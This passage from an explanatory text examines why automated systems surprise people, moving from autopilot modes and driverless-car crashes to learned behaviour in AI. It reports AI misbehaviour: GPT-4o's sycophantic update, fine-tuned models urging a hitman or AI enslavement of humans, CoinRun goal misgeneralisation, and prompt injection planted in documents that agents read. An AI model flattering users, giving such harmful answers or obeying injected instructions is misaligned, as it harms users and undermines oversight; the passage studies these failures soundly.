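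To find out what caused the surprises, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies (15%). The pilots made 28 reports about mode changes they had not commanded, 38 about how the system calculated and followed a descent, and 54 about data the computer had rejected, often because three slightly different versions of its software were in use and required different formats. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so the survey is a better guide to the kinds of problem than to how often they occurred.

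Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft. The pilots soon mastered the standard procedures, but late in their training many still had trouble with unusual situations. A pilot might be able to describe what the automatic throttles did during a normal takeoff but not apply this knowledge to an aborted one.

They then tested 20 airline pilots individually on a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the 737-300, with an average of about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. More than 14 had difficulty with seven other tasks, most of which involved unusual situations or predicting what the system would do.

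Sarter and Woods asked 20 pilots how they would abort a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttles on. Below 64 knots, the system will push the throttles forward again if a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen did not mention disconnecting it. Of the four who did, one thought it was just standard procedure and did not know why it was needed. Some of the sixteen said later that they would have held the throttles back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because pilots who did not expect the throttles to move would have had little reason to hold them.

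The pilots were only describing this procedure, so the result does not show that 80% would have failed to stop a real aircraft. Another test came closer to a real failure. During the final approach, the researchers cut off the simulated radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The only warning on the main display was that some markings disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display.

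Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to turn on a mode that would act on a new target they had set, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But many of the experienced pilots also had gaps in their knowledge. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Ordinary flights had never exposed these gaps.

### What displays and training can repair

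In nearly all these cases an instruction covered the situation and the machine carried it out. The unmet condition was that the observer must know the instruction, the state and the input. Bill did not know the thermostat's rule, and the Nest's users did not know how it revised its schedule. The crew at Bangalore apparently did not know the aircraft's mode. A few pilots in the simulator knew the relevant facts about the throttles but could not apply them when they needed to. That is closer to a failure of the fourth condition, that the chain of consequences is short enough to work out.

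Woods and Sarter found that designers often responded to such problems by saying that the system had "performed as designed". This may be true, but knowing that the machine obeyed its instructions doesn't help a pilot choose the next input. Woods and Sarter thought surprises were most likely when a system could act without an immediately preceding command, its users had gaps in their mental models of it, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next.

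Better displays can show the missing state. Sarter and Woods suggested showing the active target next to the mode, and announcing mode changes by sound or touch because pilots already have a lot to look at. A display could also show the aircraft's recent behaviour and expected path, although the forecast would depend on later events. The simplest remedy is fewer modes, but manufacturers add them to meet different customers' demands.

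A display cannot supply information that the machine lacks. Even if the Nest had shown its schedule perfectly, it would still have lacked the information that the daughter's visit was temporary. Yang and Newman proposed letting users mark an adjustment as an exception so that the system would not learn from it, but they recognised that people may not know at the time whether a change is exceptional.

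Training can correct a pilot's misunderstanding of the rules, provided that pilots practise applying them in the situations where they matter. This takes time that airlines may be unwilling to pay for. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on ordinary flights. When training methods improved, airlines under pressure to cut costs shortened the courses instead of teaching more.

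Learning the correct rule can also make people's decisions worse. Kempton thought that if everyone adopted the feedback theory, they would less often waste energy by leaving the dial too high, but some would lose their reason for turning the heat down at night. He expected the second effect to be much larger, unless people also learned how a house loses heat.

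## Why a robot's program alone does not explain what it did

A pilot surprised by a mode change can often find the active mode on a display. A driverless car's behaviour depends on its software's current estimate of what is around the car, and people in the street have no display that shows it. If that estimate is wrong, the car can follow every rule in its program and still do something that makes no sense to anyone watching.

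### From sensor readings to movement

The test car that Uber was running in Arizona in 2018 is a well-documented example of how such software works. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, described it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). While driving, the car continually repeated five steps:

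1. Its sensors measured the surroundings. It had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar unit, which measures distances with pulses of laser light.
2. The software combined the readings to detect objects and classified each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".
3. It predicted each object's path from its earlier positions, called its tracking history, and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, it generally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane.
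4. It compared the predicted paths with the car's own planned path, and changed the plan if they crossed.
5. The car steered, accelerated or braked.

A bystander sees very little of this:

| Step | What a bystander can see | What only the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | the street, and perhaps the sensors on the car | what each sensor detected, and when |
| Classification | nothing | the class of each object and every change to it |
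| Prediction | nothing | where the software expected each object to go |
| Planning | at most a turn signal | the plan, and when the software produced it |
| Movement | the car turning, slowing or speeding up | the exact timing, and which plan the movement belonged to |

The steps can be compressed into two lines:

estimate = perceive(sensor readings, stored history)

action = choose(estimate)

The street affects a self-driving car's actions only through the software's estimate of it. Suppose the program brakes if a pedestrian's predicted path crosses the car's, and two identical cars approach the same woman as she walks towards the road. The first car has tracked her for two seconds, predicts that she will step out, and brakes. A parked van hid her from the second car until a moment ago, so its software has only one position for her and no estimate of her speed, and the car keeps going.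 Someone who knew the rule and could see the woman would have wrongly predicted that the second car would brake.

A microwave oven's program alone does not explain what the oven did if its door switch gave a false reading. The problem is larger for a driverless car, which has to estimate the position, type and future path of everything near it.

### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Uber's car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no crosswalk. An Uber operator was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car's log recorded how the software had classified the woman and where it had expected her to go:

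| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | staying still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | staying still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | staying still |
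| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The changes of class mattered because whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It takes at least two positions to tell that someone is moving. A person 20 feet from a lane who walks towards it at 5 feet per second will reach it in four seconds. Two measurements half a second apart would show that she had come 2.5 feet closer, but the latest measurement alone would not show whether she was moving.

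When the software kept the same classification long enough to build up a new tracking history, it made a different error, caused by the goal it assigned to that class. It expected vehicles and bicycles to travel along their lane, so it predicted that the woman would move along the lane beside the car, when she was walking across it. Neither this prediction nor the earlier one put her in the car's path, so neither triggered the planning step to brake.

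The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributed this to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Consistently classifying her as a pedestrian might have been enough, because the software could then have predicted from her observed movement that she would cross.

The car had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 243 feet away. The system limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly it could build up, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach that limit. Under those restrictions, a car travelling at 44.8 mph stops in about 140 feet, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

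The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, with only about 75 feet left, and two more rules then applied. The first held back emergency braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Under the second rule, if the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually instead of using the maximum permitted braking to soften the impact.

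The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The car's log recorded no sensor failure and showed that the system had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash. Someone on the pavement would have seen the car drive towards her on a lit road without braking for her, and the natural explanation would have been that its sensors had failed or missed her. The car did slow slightly just before the crash because it was going to turn right at the next junction, under a plan that the software had produced 3.6 seconds before impact. A bystander who noticed it slowing might have thought it was reacting to her.

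The log shows why the car did not brake, but that is only part of why the crash happened. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone was distracting her, and it listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. The Volvo's own emergency braking was also off because Uber's system deactivated it while driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming the sensors worked ideally. The car's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

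After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the object is reclassified, and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking can't prevent a crash but can reduce its force.

### San Francisco, 2023

The second crash involved a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed it with a California regulator in January 2024, along with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024).

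At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman entered a crosswalk in downtown San Francisco against the signal. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, where a self-driving Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds later. The Cruise car's software had been tracking the woman and had checked whether her path or the Nissan's would conflict with the car's own, but not whether the two might collide with each other. After the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car sped up slightly, from 17.6 to 19.1 mph. It began to brake a quarter of a second before contact, too late to stop.

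The car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, about when she landed in its lane, to avoid her completely. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

The car then behaved much less like a human driver. It stopped 1.78 seconds after contact, then drove forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath it, reaching 7.7 mph. She was injured but survived, as Carrier Management (2024) reported.

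The car was following a rule about what to do after a collision. According to a recall notice from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, Cruise cars often pulled over out of traffic after a crash but sometimes stayed where they were. The choice depended on factors such as who was involved, how severe the collision seemed, and whether the impact was at the front or the side. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a minor scrape.

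The rule produced a terrible result because the software had made two mistakes about the situation:

- It had an inaccurate position for the woman and registered a side collision. This led it to try to stop in the outermost lane, when it should have made an emergency stop.
- The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to move. But its map had the edge of that lane labelled wrongly, and the software did not accept the position as a suitable place to stop.

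Exponent called the first mistake the root cause of the movement and the second a contributing factor. Had the software got either of them right, the car would probably have stayed where it was. Classification was very important in Tempe but made no difference here. Although the software classified the woman only intermittently, the rule treated everything that was not a vehicle the same way as a pedestrian.

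The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs, but after the impact it never classified or tracked them. From the street, it would have looked as if the car had noticed the collision, stopped, and then driven on anyway. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have continued without investigating.

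While the woman was under the car, its left rear wheel turned differently from the others. After 5.8 seconds this mismatch put the car into a fault state that made it stop, and it came to rest three seconds later. A bystander could easily have thought, wrongly, that the car had at last detected her.

People at Cruise were also slow to work out what had happened. At 12:16 a.m. its communications staff wrote in a draft note for reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman. The longest video they had at that point was 14 seconds. A contractor at the scene had seen blood two to three car lengths from where the car ended up, which was evidence that it had moved but did not show why. At 3:45 a.m. a director of systems integrity, who had looked at data from the company's remote assistance centre, told colleagues that the car had moved forward with her underneath.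 Although Cruise had written the program, its employees needed a record of that night to find out what the car had done.

In a later crash, a driverless car operated by Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and the child, who had minor injuries, walked to the kerb. A remote worker called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The car in the earlier crash also stopped and then pulled over, but in Santa Monica a person had told the car to move.

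### A school bus in Austin, 2026

Remote workers can also supply part of a car's estimate. The NTSB described such a case in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up students. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended, so Texas law required other vehicles to stop.

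1. The Waymo car stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane next to it.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed the bus.
5. The agent answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

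There was no crash. The car obeyed the law at first, waiting while four drivers broke it, and then broke it too. The record suggests that it did so because the agent answered "No", meaning that the bus had no active signals, and the rule about stopping applies only to school buses with active signals. A parent watching from the bus stop could reasonably have guessed that the car had copied the other drivers. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary report does not explain why the agent answered "No".

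Even someone who knew Waymo's program thoroughly could not have predicted the remote assistant's answer from it. Remote assistance adds input from a person whom nobody in the street can see and who may be mistaken about what is happening there.

Waymo cars had passed school buses before, for a different reason, which Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had a rule against getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The rule caused no trouble of this kind until Waymo released new software, dated 20 August 2025, that changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. Some cars waiting for a school bus then calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

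In this case the behaviour changed although the rule did not, because a different part of the software was supplying the rule with different estimates. Even an engineer who had checked the rule line by line could have missed the problem. When the NHTSA opened an investigation, it described an incident in which a Waymo car stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its left side, passing close to students who were getting off. Anyone watching would find it hard to guess that a rule meant to help buses could make a car do this.

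Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying still for a school bus. The Austin incident happened two months later. Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) that most of the incidents known to the NHTSA happened after the update, and that the agency opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The recall report therefore may not explain every case of a Waymo car passing a school bus.

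Waymo disputes that its cars are unusually dangerous near buses. In a statement in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, its chief safety officer said that the cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week, that none of the incidents had involved a collision, and that the company was confident its cars performed better than human drivers. That could be true even if the incidents were hard to explain, because how often a machine makes mistakes is a separate question from how easily people can read its behaviour.

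### When one network replaces the separate steps

Investigators could reconstruct these events because the software had a modular design, with separate parts that had recognisable jobs. In Uber's car, the classification step passed a class such as "bicycle" to the prediction step, which was ​logged. Such a class is useful to investigators because it means roughly the same thing to the software's designers as to everyone else.

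An end-to-end system replaces most or all of these steps with a single neural network, a large mathematical function whose numbers come from training on examples of driving. The network takes in sensor data and outputs steering commands or a planned path. A developer could record the result of every calculation in between, but nobody assigned those results a meaning, so the record would contain no entry such as "bicycle, staying still".

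Suppose Uber's car had used a network like this and had driven exactly the same way. Investigators would still have had the video, the lidar readings, the speed and the time of the operator's last-moment steering. They could have shown that the sensors detected the woman and that the car did not brake for her. But they would have had no record of how the system's classification of her changed or which paths it predicted for her, and no rule about tracking history to identify as the cause. They might also have been unable to tell that the car was slowing for a turn. To repair the fault, Uber would have had to train the network further and test whether the behaviour had gone away, rather than change one rule.

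Developers can recover some of what is missing by replaying the recorded sensor data through the same version of the network and changing one thing at a time. If the car brakes when an engineer removes the bicycle from the recording, the bicycle probably contributed to the failure. This resembles changing one entry in the oven's table, but each replay tests only one altered scene. An unrealistic alteration may also produce a response that the network would never give on a real street.

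Another method is to train the network to produce extra outputs, such as a list of the objects around the car, their expected paths, or a sentence explaining the manoeuvre. These outputs look like the log of a modular system, but they are weaker evidence because they may have no effect on the steering. In Uber's car, the planning step used the predicted paths, so a wrong path in the log was part of the cause. A network with extra outputs, however, could correctly list a pedestrian and still steer as if she were not there. Investigators would need further tests to find out whether the list and the steering relied on the same information.

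Modular designs have their own weakness, because information can get lost between the steps. The Tempe crash shows how serious this can be. The sensors measured the woman's position repeatedly as she crossed the road, but each time the system reclassified her, it left her earlier positions out of its prediction. A single network has no such hand-off, so it might have made better use of the same measurements, but it could also have failed in a way that was harder to find.

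Many real systems combine the two designs. A modular system often uses a trained network to classify objects, so its log may record that the class changed from "vehicle" to "bicycle" but not what in the image caused the change. An end-to-end system may have handwritten checks around it, such as a speed limit or a separate emergency brake. An investigator can read those checks as easily as Uber's one-second delay, but they explain the car's behaviour only when one of them takes effect.

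## Learned behaviour that nobody wrote down

Learned behaviour comes from adjusting a model's numbers using data or rewards, instead of writing a rule. When a neural network drives a car, its braking is learned behaviour, and so is most of what a modern language model does.

### What the developer writes

The developer of a trained model writes or chooses four things:

1. An architecture, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The symbol θ stands for all of them together.
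2. Data, such as text, recordings of driving, or the levels of a video game.
3. A measure of error, called the loss. For a model that predicts text, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. In reinforcement learning the developer writes a reward for good results instead, and the loss is the reward with a minus sign.
4. A procedure that repeatedly changes the parameters by small amounts to reduce the loss.

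A single line summarises the aim:

θ* ≈ argmin E[L(θ; data)]

L is the loss, E is the average over the data, and argmin gives the parameters that minimise this average. The formula uses ≈ because training usually stops at parameters that are good enough. The model's behaviour is what the function does with parameters θ*. A developer can print out every parameter but won't find the rule "brake for pedestrians" written in any of them.

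The data also leave open what the function will do in new cases. Suppose a program has to learn which places in a video game are worth reaching, using two yes-or-no features:

score = a × (coin here) + b × (end of level here)

In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, where both features equal 1 and the correct score is 1. The loss there is (1 − a − b)², so any a and b that add up to 1 give zero loss. The program's score depends only on the coin if a = 1 and b = 0, and only on the end of the level if a = 0 and b = 1. The training data doesn't favour either version, but once someone moves the coin, the two give opposite scores at the coin and at the end of the level.

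Which of them training produces depends on the procedure and its starting point. If a and b both start at 0, the usual procedure raises them equally and stops at 0.5 each. If a starts at 0 and b at 0.8, it stops at a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. The computer carries out the same procedure correctly in both runs.

### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers have done this experiment with CoinRun, a game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin.

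In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on 100,000 levels of this kind, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally passed the coin and continued to the end of the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, testing their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple program that only moved right, with random jumps, collected it by accident in 55.50%. The researchers thought the agent's small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, with the coin in plain view behind it, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. The coin may still have had some influence, because Langosco and colleagues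 found that their agent missed it somewhat less often than an agent unable to see it would have.

Someone who had read the reward function, or had watched the agent collect thousands of coins in training, would have predicted that it would go to the coin. The reward function was correct, unlike the order in Wiener's story of the bottle factory. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its developers rewarded.

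Even "go to the end of the level" only roughly describes what the agent had learned. In training, the coin lay next to a wall at the end. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent walked through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to those values. This part and the part that chooses actions had trained on the same reward but learned different substitutes for the coin.

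The repair was easy once the researchers realised that the agent could have learned more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues used their company's proprietary method to generate two candidate goals, which a person could choose between by looking at two pictures. After the right goal was selected and the agent was trained further, it collected 71.70% of the moved coins.

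### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally produced the kind of failure that the CoinRun researchers had set up on purpose. An update made GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

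The company finished releasing the update on 25 April. Two days later it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's request, to reduce the flattery. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains updates to its models. The model first learns from examples of ideal responses. It then writes its own responses, which are scored using several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the model's behaviour depends on the relative weights of these signals.

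The April update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the total reward is:

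reward = (1 − w) × (main signal) + w × (user feedback)

| Response | Main signal | User feedback | Reward if w = 0.2 | Reward if w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training favours the candid response when w is 0.2 and the flattering one when w is 0.4, although nobody has written an instruction to flatter.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a behaviour specification, a published document describing how a developer's AI model is meant to behave, and it already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals were so clearly different from the ones it wanted. Anyone who had relied on the Model Spec to predict the update's behaviour would have been wrong.

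OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

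The explanation is plausible but incomplete. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and reported no test in which it retrained the model without the new signal. Its first statement blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison quoted that statement in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and found it "relatively thin". Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found wording that could have encouraged the flattery. If he was right, a written instruction may have been part of the cause.

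### Training on insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a model whose advice about marriage changed after it learned to write bad code, a case they first reported in February 2025. This change is much harder to understand than flattery, which might be expected from a model that learns from users' approval.

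Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for help and the response gave code with a security flaw that it did not mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on tasks it had not seen.

The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to coding and had another language model score the answers for harm. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or otherwise contrary to what the developers intended. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. When a user asked what to do about a husband they had had enough of, the fine-tuned model suggested hiring a hitman. In other answers, it said that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

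Betley and colleagues also trained models on other data to find out what mattered:

| Training examples | Result |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, without explanation | misaligned answers on many subjects |
| Secure code | no similar effect |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example for teaching | no similar effect |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | the model agrees to more harmful requests, but without the broad change |

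Two of these experiments used the same insecure code and differed only in the requests. Betley and colleagues therefore suggested that the model's broader behaviour depends on the intent the examples seem to show, as well as on what the responses contain. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

Training on other kinds of data can also make models misaligned. Betley and colleagues told a model to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue sequences of numbers, and deleted the instruction from the resulting examples. Models trained on these examples gave misaligned answers, especially when questions were formatted like the examples. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8% after training on narrow medical data, 34.5% after financial data and 27.3% after sports data, each measured over 1,344 responses.

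These percentages are hard to compare. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a misalignment rate depends on the judge model, the threshold and the questions asked. Models with similar rates can also misbehave in very different ways. The 20% figure therefore measures answers to eight selected questions, not how often the model would give harmful answers in ordinary use.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

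Betley and colleagues wrote that their first findings surprised even researchers in the field. This is their own account, and it doesn't show that nobody could have predicted the effect.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested prediction more systematically, but with AI models as the forecasters instead of people. They wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a particular kind of misbehaviour, such as deception. One measure was how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the misbehaviour increased than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when they were shown 100 training examples and a description of the model being fine-tuned.

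A forecaster that Chen and colleagues built reached 0.80. It combined a language model's reading of the dataset with statistics from earlier training runs on other models and datasets. Its success therefore depended on knowing how similar training had turned out, much as predictions about Langton's ant depend on having seen earlier runs. The study covered only datasets of 1,000 examples. It measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to these may not match what it does in conversation.

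Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is an ordinary and predictable result of the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each test question lay from the average for the training examples. Questions closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse correlation.

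This is good evidence that the misbehaviour follows a pattern. But Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 questions, chose the layer of each network that gave the best correlation, and used questions they had selected because a model could answer them harmfully. Their result helps to predict which kinds of question will get the worst answers, but it does not show that we can predict the answer to a single question.

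### How people explain learned behaviour afterwards

An investigator of the Tempe crash could point to the rule that discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. Learned behaviour has no such written rule, so researchers study it with other methods.

If retraining a model with only one factor changed also changes its behaviour, that factor was part of the cause. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code containing the same advice, and made similar changes to other datasets. Across the models and datasets they tested, changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. This shows that format affects misalignment, but it doesn't explain how.

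Researchers can also easily change more than one thing without noticing. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but the main reason was a difference in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. Retraining also takes time and computing power. One run of the CoinRun agent took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, and repeating the full training of a large language model for every hypothesis would be far too expensive.

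OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually complete example of tracing a learned behaviour to training data and rewards. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI found that a selectable "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

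OpenAI then checked the reward signal it had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the signal tended to score responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other responses to the same task. The company had applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality. OpenAI had also included the models' own responses in later training data, which probably reinforced the habit.

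The investigation had advantages that others would lack. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, whereas flattery is harder to detect. Only OpenAI had the reward scores and the training data, but it still found the cause only after it had begun training its next model, GPT-5.5. When that model also tended to mention goblins, the company added a written instruction to suppress the mentions. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data for later training, but it did not report an experiment to separate the effects of these two changes.

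As a neural network processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that accompany a behaviour, then strengthen or remove one to see whether the behaviour changes. Betley and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Miles Wang and others that found one such pattern, a "toxic persona" feature. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, and it then became active on questions unrelated to coding. This could explain why training a model on insecure code also changes its advice about marriage.

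However, an internal feature found in one model may not explain another model's behaviour. Li and colleagues compared patterns associated with misalignment in copies of the same model trained on different data. On a measure where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated ones, the copy trained on bad medical advice scored 0.77 against the copy trained on risky financial advice, but −0.04 against the copy trained on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code pattern from the medical model made it more misaligned. A name such as "toxic persona" can also suggest more understanding than researchers have, because they choose the name after looking at the text that activates the feature.

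### Whether training counts as telling

A defender of "it does what it was told" can reply that none of these models departed from its instructions. The computer carried out the training procedure exactly, and the finished model then performed exactly the calculations its parameters required. Nothing had broken, unlike in the oven with the welded connector.

This reply is correct about causes and useful. It rules out a malfunction and discourages people from thinking that GPT-4o turned evil on its own after 6,000 coding examples. It also suggests where to look for an explanation, since OpenAI found the source of the goblins by checking what it had rewarded.

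But the reply does not explain why the CoinRun agent ran past the coin. If the researchers had put the coin in random places in 2% of the training levels, the computer would have followed the same procedure just as exactly, and the agent would have been much more likely to go to the coin. The procedure was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the positions of the coins. The reply also cannot show that anyone foresaw or intended the result. OpenAI's written intention, for example, was that its model should not flatter people.

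The finished parameters are explicit, and the computer follows them at every step, so the defender could instead call them the instructions. But nobody wrote them, just as Samuel did not choose the weights in his checkers program, and researchers trying to read them have so far worked out only fragments of what they do.

The defender's other option is to count the training data as part of what the model was told. This works fairly well for CoinRun, where 100,000 levels in a sense taught the agent that going right is always rewarded. It works badly for the insecure code, because the examples contained no advice about husbands and the same code had no such effect when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code. Betley and colleagues found out what the examples had taught the model by training it and then asking it questions, which is too late for anyone who wants to predict its answers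 from its instructions.

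## AI agents that interpret goals given in ordinary language

A language model only produces text. To build an AI agent, developers put the model inside an ordinary program that treats some of this text as commands and carries them out, for example by opening a file, searching the web or sending an email. Anyone with the source code can read the surrounding program much as they would read an oven's rules. But the model's choice of commands is learned, so no written rule determines which command will come next.

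### How a request becomes a series of actions

An agent handles a request in a loop:

1. The program puts together a single text. It contains the system prompt, a description of the available tools, the user's request and any documents that came with it.
2. The model processes this text and produces a step, often after writing a chain of thought, which is text it produces while working towards an answer or action.
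3. If the step is a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the text.
4. The model processes the longer text and produces another step.
5. The loop ends when the model writes a final reply instead of a command, or when the agent reaches a limit on time or cost.

Two lines summarise this:

action = choose(text so far)

next text = text so far + action + result

The result depends on what is in the folder or on the website the agent opens. After the first few steps, the text may therefore be mostly material that neither the user nor the developer has seen.

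Labels in the text mark the source of each part, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than a web page. This weighting is also learned, and nothing in the program guarantees that a sentence in a document will not affect the next action. Attackers exploit this by planting instructions in documents and web pages, which is called prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a separate section of tests for it. A document can also misdirect an agent by accident. Suppose a colleague left a note in a folder saying "everything in here can go", and someone has since filled the folder with new work. An agent that opens the note may treat it as permission to delete the new work.

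### What "clear out my old files" leaves open

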